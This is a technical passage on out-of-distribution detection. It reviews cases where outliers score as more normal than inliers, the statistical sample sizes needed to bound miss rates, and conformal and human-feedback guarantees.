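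The same push towards extreme scores could give some unsafe text a probability near 0, so that the monitor accepts it overconfidently. Results at false positive rates of 1% to 5% can't show how common this is, because unsafe text counts as a miss whether it scores just below the threshold or 0.

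## Experiments in which outliers look more normal than inliers

For ordinary outliers, published figures usually don't show whether the FNR at 95% FPR (m) is above or below the 5% that a random score would give. In some experiments, m is clearly above 5% because the detector ranks most outliers as more normal than most inliers. It can then approach 100%, and a stricter threshold removes inliers faster than outliers.

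### Generative models and simple images

A generative model of images estimates an image's *likelihood*, which is its probability (strictly, its probability density) under the training distribution. Likelihood seems a natural basis for an outlier detector, which can use the negative log-likelihood as its score so that improbable images score high.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow turns an image into random-looking noise through a series of reversible steps. The image's likelihood follows exactly from the density of the noise and how much the steps stretch or compress the space around the image.

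They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The table gives the average score in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower score means a more probable image.

| Training set | New inliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

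Both models assigned higher probability to the outliers than to the inliers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that the whole distribution had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap.

Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than they gave the inliers. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), showed the same reversal. It was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models hardly changed the result. But a model trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods.

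Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the test with a newer type of flow and measured an AUROC of 10.5% for house numbers against CIFAR-10. This is far worse than random, but m could still be zero, because only an AUROC below 5% guarantees that m is above zero. If the two sets of scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, m would be about 55%.

#### Why the likelihood is higher

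Nalisnick and colleagues trace the reversal to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. For a flow that stretches space by the same amount everywhere, an approximation gives the difference in average log-likelihood:

house numbers − CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds that of house numbers in the three colour channels. a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No term can be negative, so the approximation predicts that house numbers will get the higher likelihood whatever weights the model learns. The researchers checked this by moving images' pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, and the likelihoods rose.

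A simpler example shows how an input can be both highly probable and obviously unusual. Suppose each inlier is a list of 3,072 independent numbers from N(0, 1), and each outlier is the same kind of list but with a standard deviation of 0.9. A perfect model of the inliers gives the highest likelihood to lists with the smallest sum of squares. This sum averages 3,072 for inliers, with a standard deviation of 78, and 2,488 for outliers, with a standard deviation of 63. The 5th percentile for inliers is about 2,943. Practically every outlier has a sum below that, so m is practically 100%.

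The most probable list is all zeros, although no real inlier looks like that. Similarly, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single uniform colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

This can hide camera faults from a detector. Bomatter and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 test photographs in 19 ways and treated the results as outliers. The likelihood detected added noise almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 19% for reduced contrast, 20% for one kind of blur and 26% for an out-of-focus lens. All three changes remove detail, so the damaged photographs tended to look more normal than intact ones.

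#### Would a better model help?

Researchers disagree about the cause. Bomatter and colleagues describe several explanations from earlier work. One is that the most probable inputs lie outside the region that contains almost all real inliers, as in the example of the lists. Another is that the model's estimates contain errors, and a third is that the likelihood mostly reflects low-level features that many image sets share.

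Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of the inliers would not be a reliable detector. In their example, inliers follow N(0, 1) and outliers follow N(2, 1). A perfect model scores each input by its distance from 0, which works out to an AUROC of 85.5% and an m of 0.7%. A model that wrongly places the inliers far below zero ranks inputs by their value, like detector P, so its AUROC is 92.1% and its m is 0.013%. The wrong model detects outliers better because its error happens to be in the direction away from them. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, the outlier density divided by the inlier density, and a model of the inliers provides only the denominator.

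The same conflict appeared in real features from a network trained on ImageNet. Making a statistical model of the features fit the inliers less well steadily improved its detection of outliers.

### Testing whether an image is typical

If outliers can have unusually high likelihoods, a detector could reject images for high likelihoods as well as low ones. A *typicality* test does this by using an outlier score equal to the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average for training images. In the example of the lists, this test would catch practically every outlier.

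The typicality test fails when the outliers' likelihoods cluster around the inliers' average. CIFAR-10 contains both plain and highly detailed photographs, so its likelihoods vary widely. The likelihoods of celebrity faces overlap with them but are more concentrated. Bomatter and colleagues found that the test had an AUROC of only 42.1% for faces, and that some faces had very low outlier scores. The test therefore catches outliers whose likelihoods are too high, but accepts those whose likelihoods are close to average, even at a very strict threshold.

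Their own method ignores the likelihood and examines the noise that the flow produces. For an inlier, the noise should look like 3,072 independent draws from N(0, 1). The method has four steps:

1. It runs the flow backwards to turn the image into noise.
2. It measures how far the values depart from a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling statistic.
3. It looks for repeating patterns in the noise, which would mean that the values are not independent.
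4. It ranks both results against those for held-out inliers and uses the higher rank as the outlier score.

The table compares the AUROC of the three scores. The last column is calculated from the AUROC of the new method, a goodness-of-fit test.

| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Goodness of fit | Highest possible m, goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 10.5% | 79.0% | 94.6% | 5.7% |
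| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 49.6% | 42.1% | 67.1% | 34.6% |
| Faces | House numbers | 17.9% | 65.6% | 98.6% | 1.5% |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 91.0% | 9.5% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 1.5% |

The new test removes the clear reversals, but faces are still hard to detect when CIFAR-10 images are the inliers, and m could be almost 35%. Some earlier results for this pair look much better because of how researchers resized the images. Bomatter and colleagues report that another method's AUROC was 99.9% when its developers enlarged the smaller images, which blurred them, but 50.2% when they shrank the larger images instead.

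Another earlier correction subtracts the size of the compressed image file from the score, because simple images compress well. In the same study, this correction raised the AUROC from 10.5% to 78.2% for house numbers against CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 17.9% to 7.7% for house numbers against faces.

The goodness-of-fit test has its own weakness with plain backgrounds. The flow fails to turn them into proper noise even in CIFAR-10 images, so some ordinary photographs get very high outlier scores. These false alarms affect results at lenient thresholds more than they affect m.

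### Classifiers far from their training data

Classifiers can reach the same result by a different route. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such a network becomes almost certain of one class if an input moves far enough from the origin in almost any direction. The argument runs as follows:

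1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some value of α, the result stays in the same region for ever.
3. In that region, the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. The gaps between the logits therefore grow in proportion to α.
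4. The softmax turns an ever larger gap into a probability ever closer to 1.

With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, for example, the confidence is 62% when α is 1 and 99.3% when α is 10. The proof requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by a constant only means α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

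With the maximum softmax score, an input far enough out therefore scores lower than nearly every inlier, so m is 100% for a set of such inputs.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by α until the network was 99.9% confident, to find how large α had to be. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median α was 8.1, which puts many pixels far above the maximum. But when they returned the pixels to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. The figures were similar for networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-100.

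Results are less extreme for noise that has not been rescaled. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 82.5% on blurred noise and 94.9% on inliers. The AUROC of 82.7% and conventional FPR95 of 81.8% imply that the false negative rate at 95% false positive rate is at most 14.7%.

### What a classifier's confidence measures

Outliers don't have to be far from the training data to get confident labels, as in the earlier example of the cat-dog classifier and the aeroplane. Li and colleagues argue that confidence measures how clearly one of the listed classes beats the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them.

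A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks, with a spread of confidences nearly identical to that for real trucks. In a second experiment, the classes were aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network's internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because its training did not require it to distinguish the two. A detector based on distances between these features had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

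If outliers got the same scores as the inliers as a whole, m would be 5%, the same as for a random score. But m can be higher if the outliers get the same scores as a single class. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and the most normal 5% of inliers all belong to one of them. Those inliers are half of that class, so if a set of outliers gets the same scores as the class, half of the outliers pass the strict threshold and m is 50%. With two equally common classes, m would be 10%.

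To find out how much a better detector could achieve with the same features, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both inliers and outliers, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest vision model they tested, the AUROC for ImageNet photographs of new classes was more than 5 points below 100%. They call this gap irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might have found differences that a linear one missed.

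More training data doesn't necessarily help either. Some methods estimate how uncertain a network is about its own weights, assuming this uncertainty will be high for unfamiliar inputs. As the network trains on more inliers, the uncertainty shrinks for all inputs, including outliers. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, outlier detection got worse as the training set grew.

### When the direction depends on the outlier

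If a detector ranks outliers as more normal than inliers, reversing its score fixes the problem only when the same direction is right for every kind of outlier. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) show that the right direction often differs between kinds of outlier.

The experiments concern a common test that creates outliers by holding out one class of a labelled data set. The other classes, mixed together without labels, are the inliers. The experiments held out each of ten classes in turn and used three standard outlier scores, one of which is the distance to the nearest inliers. The scores were calculated both from raw pixels and from the features of a VAE.

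On CIFAR-10 pixels, the same scoring rule gave an AUROC well above 50% for some held-out classes and well below 50% for others. The cause is similar to that for the house numbers. The nine inlier classes together cover a wide range of images, and the held-out tenth class can lie in the middle of that range, closer to most inliers than some inliers are.

Reversing the score for every input would improve detection of some outlier classes and worsen it for others. The reversed detector ranks as most normal the inputs that the original ranked as most outlying, so its m equals 1 − F, where F is the original conventional FPR95. If a class had an F of 40% under the original score, 60% of its images would pass the strict threshold under the reversed one. An operator can't choose the direction for each class, because nobody knows which kind of outlier will arrive.

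Ascárate and colleagues propose a check that requires no training, called *neighbourhood class leakage*. It is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class, averaged over all images in the data set. The leakage would be close to zero if the ten classes formed separate clusters and about 90% if they were completely mixed.

| Data set | Scores based on | Leakage | Tests with an AUROC below 50% |
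|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Pixels | 24% | 3% |
| FashionMNIST | VAE features | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 76% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE features | 79% | 50% |
| Imagenette (part of ImageNet) | Pixels | 78% | 43% |
| Imagenette (part of ImageNet) | VAE features | 84% | 50% |

Reversals are more frequent where leakage is high, but the evidence is only six combinations, which fall into two groups. Within FashionMNIST, leakage is nearly the same for pixels and features, while the share of reversals differs by 20 percentage points. The check also needs labelled outliers, so it can be used to assess a benchmark but not to warn the operator of a working system. The scores in the study are simpler than most modern detectors, and the study does not claim that every detector will reverse on these data.

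A mistake in the benchmark can also cause a reversal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a case where the "outliers" included a class the network had trained on. The AUROC was 32.6%, which allows an m as high as 71%. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC to 91.1%, which limits m to 9.4%. A high m therefore doesn't show that a detector is dangerous unless the outliers it accepts really are outliers.

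### Deliberately altered inliers

The most extreme reversals come from deliberately altered images. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors, including many that do well on ordinary benchmarks, on such images. They slightly changed test images from the classifier's own classes so that a person would still see the same object but the classifier would usually assign the wrong label.

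These images are altered inliers rather than pictures of something new, and most of the detectors' designers had not tested for them. Accepting one is still harmful because the classifier may mislabel it. One of the alterations caused a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet to misclassify 99.97% of images.

The table shows how the detectors ranked images with this alteration against unaltered ones. The last column is calculated from the AUROC.

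| Detector | AUROC | Possible m |
|---|---|---|
| Eight detectors, including the energy score | 0.07–0.21% | At least about 96% |
| ODIN | 0.91% | At least 82% |
| Maximum softmax score | 4.08% | At least 18% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (KNN) | 55.74% | 0–47% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.23% | 0–5.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 0–0.1% |

An AUROC of 0.2% means that an altered image scores higher than an unaltered one in only 1 of 500 pairs. The lower limit on m is then 1 − 0.002/0.05, or 96%. If the model were used only on the inputs that look most normal, with a threshold that rejected 95% of unaltered images, it would still be used on at least 96% of the altered ones.

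The two detectors that did well measure the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes, adjusted for how the features normally vary together. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this score's success to the adjustment.

That success didn't carry over to every alteration. On images with a weaker alteration, which fooled the classifier 93% of the time, the ordinary Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 52.9%, the lowest of all 16 detectors. The others improved or fell to between 60% and 74%. A detector's m for one kind of altered image is therefore a poor guide to its m for another.

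The researchers had full access to the classifier when they altered the images, so the results show what a capable attacker can do. The results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary outliers get such low scores.

### Training on stand-in outliers

Several remedies try to lower a network's confidence on outliers during training. *Outlier exposure* adds a second collection of images, the stand-in outliers, to the training data. The network then minimizes:

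total loss = classification loss on inliers + λ × penalty on stand-in outliers

λ is the weight of the penalty. For a classifier, the penalty is smallest when every class gets the same probability on a stand-in outlier, such as 10% each for ten classes.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced the method, reports that what the network learns from the stand-ins also works for outliers from other distributions. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that stand-ins are necessary because it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent those the system will meet. The stand-ins usually come from a large and varied collection, such as the text dataset C4 for language models.

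Li and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using photographs from ImageNet classes as stand-ins for outliers. The method improved detection for most sets of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It therefore extends to some unseen outliers, but not necessarily to all.

Outlier exposure made the classifier less accurate on ordinary inliers, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of known classes in an altered form, such as a different style or quality. The training had made it uncertain about a wide range of images, including some it should have recognized.

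#### Noise as a stand-in

Hein and colleagues used noise instead, to avoid guessing what real outliers look like. Half of each training batch was either random noise or training images with their pixels shuffled, blurred in both cases. A stronger version, called ACET, searches near each noise image for the variation on which the network is most confident and lowers the confidence there.

The table compares ordinary training with ACET for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are calculated from the AUROC and conventional FPR95.

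| Outliers | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, ACET | Highest possible m, ordinary | Highest possible m, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 66.7% | 67.7% | 10.5% | 12.0% |

ACET greatly improved the detection of house numbers, which it had never seen in training, but made almost no difference for outliers that, like the inliers, are ordinary photographs. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the outliers' image structure resembles that of the inliers.

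Unlike outlier exposure in Li and colleagues' test, ACET had little effect on accuracy. The error rate fell from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100. The main drawback is computing time, because the search near each noise image takes 40 steps.

The weaker version, without the search, shows that a network can learn to give low confidence to only a narrow range of noise images. After training, its confidence on new noise images averaged 10%, which is ideal for ten classes, and the AUROC was 100%. But when Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise to raise the network's confidence, the average rose to 98.5%. The AUROC of 3.2% and conventional FPR95 of 98.3% imply that at least 65% of the adjusted images would pass a threshold that rejected 95% of inliers. With ACET, at most about 0.1% would pass such a threshold.

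Even ACET doesn't remove the underlying problem, since the theorem applies to any ReLU network. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on noise rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

### Certified limits on confidence

Training on stand-ins gives a measured improvement on the outliers tested, but doesn't guarantee one on others. A certified limit is a mathematically proven maximum for the confidence on any input that meets a stated condition.

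Hein and colleagues prove such a limit for *radial basis function* (RBF) networks. These compute each logit by comparing the input with every training example, and the influence of an example falls off rapidly with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training example. The confidence is at most 1/K + ε if:

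r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln[W / ln(1 + Kε)]

Here K is the number of classes, γ controls how quickly an example's influence falls off, and W is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With K = 10, γ = 1, W = 10 and ε = 0.01, the condition is r ≥ 2.16. Any input at that distance or further has a confidence of at most 11%, whether it is noise, a house number or a kind of input nobody anticipated.

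A much looser limit would be enough to control m. If the most confident 5% of inliers all have a confidence above 99%, an outlier with a certified confidence of at most 90% can't pass the strict threshold. It could still pass the more lenient threshold used for conventional FPR95, so the same certificate might not limit that metric.

The guarantee depends on distance, so it doesn't cover an outlier that lies close to a training example. A picture of a dog that closely resembles a training picture of a cat could still get a confident label. Hein and colleagues give no measurements of how well RBF networks detect outliers, so the practical gain is unknown. They proved the guarantee only for RBF networks, and in 2018 they called a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

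## Statistical evidence: how many samples a miss rate needs and what can be guaranteed

A measured FNR at 95% FPR (m) is an estimate from two samples. The inliers set the threshold, which estimates the 5th percentile of all inlier scores. The detector misses some proportion of the sampled outliers at that threshold, usually a small one, and that proportion is m. If either sample is too small, a detector can look much safer or much worse than it is.

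### How many outliers a small miss rate needs

If the outliers are independent draws from one distribution and the threshold is fixed, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true miss rates compatible with the count. For small proportions, the Wilson interval works better than the familiar "plus or minus two standard errors", which can extend below zero. For k misses among n outliers, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its limits are:

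[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Misses | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 3% | 1.0–8.5% |
| 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 2.1–4.3% |
| 300 of 10,000 | 3% | 2.7–3.4% |

A test with 1,000 outliers can show that the detector does better than a random score, but a test with 100 can't, because the interval for the miss rate then includes 5%, the miss rate of a random score.

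A test with no misses at all needs a separate calculation. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of catching all n outliers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. If a detector catches all 100 outliers in a test, the result shows only that its miss rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 outliers without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The liver-outline detector described earlier caught all 18 failures in its tests, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 15%, even if the 18 are treated as a single random sample.

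The rule of three is one-sided, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit. The Wilson interval splits the risk between its two ends, so with no misses in 100 samples its upper limit is 3.7%.

### How many inliers fix the threshold

With 200 inliers, the threshold is the 10th lowest score. A few unusually low scores in the sample would move it noticeably, so the detector would reject more or less than 95% of new inliers.

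The size of this error doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, as long as ties are rare. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain that the true share of inliers beyond such a threshold follows a beta distribution. When they split about 530,000 pictures of house numbers into 53 sets of 10,000 and set a threshold on each, the results closely matched this distribution.

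With the threshold at the 10th lowest of 200 scores, the true share of inliers accepted follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution. The table gives the ranges that contain this share 95% of the time.

| Inliers | Threshold | True share of inliers accepted | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10th lowest | 2.4–8.4% | 91.6–97.6% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 3.7–6.4% | 93.6–96.3% |
| 9,000 | 450th lowest | 4.6–5.5% | 94.5–95.4% |

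A random score tested with 200 inliers could therefore give an m anywhere from 2.4% to 8.4%, even with unlimited outliers. For detector Q from the earlier example, whose true m is 3.2%, the same thresholds would give values from 2.6% to 3.7%. The error is smaller because few of Q's outliers score near the threshold.

An approximate formula combines the two sources of error:

standard error of m ≈ √[m(1 − m)/n_out + k² × 0.05 × 0.95/n_in]

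Here n_out and n_in are the numbers of outliers and inliers, and k is the slope of the ROC curve at a false positive rate of 95%. The slope is 1 for a random score and about 0.18 for detector Q. With 200 inliers and 1,000 outliers, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for the random score, mostly because of the inliers, and 0.6 points for detector Q, mostly because of the outliers. Collecting more outliers would therefore reduce the standard error for detector Q, but only slightly for the random score.

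The slope is hard to estimate from small samples. One can instead use a bootstrap, which resamples the inliers and outliers with replacement and recalculates both the threshold and the miss rate each time. Keeping the original threshold would leave out the error from the inliers. A bootstrap can't help when there are no misses and all the outliers are far above the threshold, because the new samples will have no misses either.

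### Guarantees about inliers

*Conformal* methods use held-out inliers to limit the false positive rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version that ranks each new input among n held-out inliers. In the terms used here, where higher scores mean more outlying, the rank gives a p-value:

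p-value = (1 + number of held-out inliers that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects the input if the p-value is at most a chosen limit α. With 99 held-out inliers and α = 5%, it rejects an input if at most four of them score at least as high. A new inlier is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. The argument requires the new inlier to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the inputs is equally likely.

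This guarantee is an average over many possible sets of held-out inliers, but an operator has only one. Bates and colleagues therefore construct p-values that hold for a particular set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With the same kind of guarantee, they also bound the false positive rate at every threshold at once, so an operator can look at the results before choosing a threshold. Novello and colleagues apply this correction to outlier-detection benchmarks and warn that finite test sets can make the usual metrics too optimistic.

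#### Setting a threshold for factory inspection

The same kind of guarantee appears in Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, which tests detectors of product defects. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the detector and everything that affects its scores.
2. Score 150 normal images that the detector has not used, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
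3. Use the binomial distribution to find the lowest rank that limits the false positive rate to 10% with at least 95% confidence. With 150 images, it is the 142nd.
4. Reject a product only if its score is strictly above that image's score.

The 135th score would leave exactly 10% of the sample above it, but the true share above it could easily be larger. Using the 142nd score allows for this error and gives 96.9% confidence that the true share is at most 10%. The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, because the detector accepts scores equal to the threshold.

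A stricter limit on false alarms needs more normal images:

| Highest false positive rate allowed | Normal images needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers match those in the rule of three because both calculations find how many independent trials without an event are enough to limit its probability. 150 images are too few to establish a 1% limit. Even if the threshold is the highest of the 150 scores, the confidence that the limit holds is only 78%.

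On one set of products, average false positive rates on new normal images ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%. On another, one of six runs exceeded the 10% limit, with 97 false alarms in 786 images (12.3%). The guarantee allows occasional failures like this. It also assumes independent images from an unchanged production process, so 150 photographs from one batch may provide much less evidence than 150 independent ones.

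A threshold set to limit false alarms does not limit misses. Across three runs, one detector caught between 45.5% and 87.9% of small defects, with an average of 71%. Its AUROC averaged 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006. The runs used different images both to build the detector and to set the threshold, so the threshold may not explain all of the variation in defects caught.

#### A cautious threshold for m

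Deng's procedure can also protect against underestimating m. If the threshold is too low, the detector rejects more than 95% of inliers and the measured miss rate is too small. Setting the procedure's limit to 95% instead of 10% gives a threshold at which, with the chosen confidence, the true false positive rate is at most 95% and the miss rate is therefore at least m.

With 200 inliers, the calculation sets the threshold at the 16th lowest score instead of the 10th. If the detector misses 4% of outliers at that threshold, 4% as an upper limit on the miss rate m accounts for error in the threshold, but not for the limited number of outliers tested, which requires a further upper limit. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the threshold and the miss rate limit each need 97.5% confidence.

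### Guarantees about misses

A guarantee about misses needs some information about outliers. Researchers have obtained it from labelled examples, from unlabelled data with a known share of outliers, and from people who check inputs while the system runs.

#### Labelled unsafe examples

Luo and colleagues apply conformal methods to past examples of unsafe situations. Their system predicts how close another car will come and compares this with its predictions for the unsafe examples. It warns the driver unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of those examples.

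With 30 unsafe examples and a limit of 5% on misses, the system gives no warning only if the new situation looks safer than all 30. If the new situation is unsafe and exchangeable with the examples, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31. The probability that it looks the safest, and that the system therefore misses it, is 1/31, or 3.2%.

The 3.2% is consistent with the rule of three, which allows a miss rate of up to 9.5% after 30 outliers without a miss, because the 3.2% is an average over possible sets of 30 examples. For one set in 20, the true miss rate at the resulting threshold would be above 9.5%. Luo and colleagues argue that the average is enough for individual drivers, who rarely face more than one such situation, but may be less reassuring to the operator of a large fleet, where misses could be correlated. Failures were not highly correlated in the two driving datasets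 they examined.

The guarantee holds however bad the detector is, because the system can always warn more often. Luo and colleagues prove that if such a system uses only the order of the scores, T unsafe examples and a miss limit of ε require a false positive rate of at least:

1 − (1 + T)ε

With four examples and a 1% limit, this is 95%. More examples remove this restriction but can't improve the detector's ranking, so meeting any miss limit below m still requires a false positive rate above 95%.

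#### Unlabelled data with a known share of outliers

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, need no labelled outliers. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects, where scientists may know roughly what share of a sample belongs to species missing from the training data. The method uses a clean set of inliers and a mixed, unlabelled set. If a share α of the mixed set are outliers, the share of outliers at or below any threshold is:

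FNR = [share of mixed set accepted − (1 − α) × share of clean set accepted] / α

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 insects, 100 are outliers, and 860 insects score at or below a threshold that accepts 95% of the clean set. About 855 of the 900 inliers should be among those 860, which leaves five outliers and an estimated miss rate of 5%. If the threshold actually accepted 94% of inliers, about 846 inliers would be among the 860, and the estimated miss rate would be 14%. A one-point error in the inlier share changes the estimate by nine points because the calculation divides by the outlier fraction α, which is small.

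Liu and colleagues prove that the miss rate exceeds the target by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each set contains more than this number of inputs:

n = ½ × ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

For an ε of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula gives an n of about 315,000 with 10% outliers and about 35 million with 1% outliers. Simulations show that the formula overestimates how much data is needed. On several datasets with roughly 1,500 to 14,000 inputs in each set, the detector caught close to the intended 95% of outliers. On six standard datasets, the false positive rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

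The method assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. If the operator knows only an upper limit on α, the detector must also be "admissible", meaning that at every threshold it accepts at least as large a share of inliers as of outliers. At a false positive rate of 95%, the detector accepts 5% of inliers, so m must be at most 5%. A detector with a higher m is not admissible, and the method can underestimate its misses.

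For example, suppose 40% of outliers pass the strict threshold, α is really 5% and the operator uses an upper limit of 10%. The formula then counts one inlier as an outlier for every real outlier, so its estimate is the average of their pass rates, 40% and 5%, or 22.5%. Even with an admissible detector, overestimating α by no more than one percentage point increased the false positive rate by between 1 and 34 points in the experiments.

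#### Human checks during use

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, adjust the threshold as outliers arrive. They treat inliers as positive, so their "false positive rate" is the miss rate here. The system works as follows:

1. It starts by sending every input to an expert, who labels it as an inlier or an outlier.
2. It estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold and adds a margin for sampling error.
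3. It chooses the most lenient threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.
4. It continues to send all rejected inputs to the expert, along with a random 20% of accepted ones. Each outlier found among the accepted inputs counts as five misses, to allow for those nobody checked.

The random checks help find outliers that the detector confidently accepts, because even an outlier with the lowest possible score has a 20% chance of reaching the expert, which it would not have under any threshold.

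The guarantee assumes independent inputs and a fixed distribution of outliers. In a simulation with 20% outliers, the expert had to label an average of 1,770 inputs before the system could accept any without a check. With 2.5% outliers, the average was 14,167. Both averages correspond to about 354 outliers, six times the 59 that the rule of three requires for a 5% limit. The method needs more outliers because its error margin must hold at every threshold and at all times. The simulations used smaller constants than the theorem, so they test a less cautious version of the method.

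Vishwakarma and colleagues also changed the outliers halfway through some runs, for example from digits, house numbers and textures to photographs. The miss rate then exceeded 5% until the system had received enough of the new outliers. Using only recent outliers shortened this period but required a wider margin for error, so the system sent more inliers to the expert.

#### Outliers of an unforeseen kind

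None of these guarantees covers a kind of outlier that was absent from the data. A past collision may not be exchangeable with a new type of accident. The mixed sample of insects contains no information about a species that arrives next year, and the human-checked system can respond to new outliers only after some have appeared in its input.

Any limit on the miss rate depends on which outliers will arrive, and more data of the same kind can't change that. If a detector accepts even some inputs that are not inliers, a set of outliers made up entirely of those inputs has a miss rate of 100%. Liu and colleagues consider this dependence acceptable for insect surveys, but say that their form of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose the outliers.

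### Results for each kind of outlier

An average over several sets of outliers can hide one set that passes almost whole. In this invented test, each of 40 sets contains 100 outliers:

| Detector | Misses in sets 1–39 | Misses in set 40 | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 92 of 3,900 | 3 of 100 | 95 of 4,000 (2.4%) |
| U | 0 of 3,900 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

Both detectors have the same m and the same Wilson interval, from 1.9% to 2.9%. But if a tenth of the outliers in use resemble set 40, detector U misses 9.5% of all outliers, and if most do, it misses most of them. The interval is correct only if the different kinds of outlier arrive in the same proportions as in the test.

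Real detectors can fail on one kind of outlier in this way. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested 296 image classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs of new classes, and on synthetic images such as noise, which should be easy to detect. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest error rates on NINCO, below 30% for the best. But with some similarly trained classifiers, the same method had error rates of 20% to 80% on the synthetic images. The size of the steps in the last stage of training accounted for much of this difference. A good result on difficult outliers therefore doesn't guarantee one on easy outliers, although these rates are not values of m.

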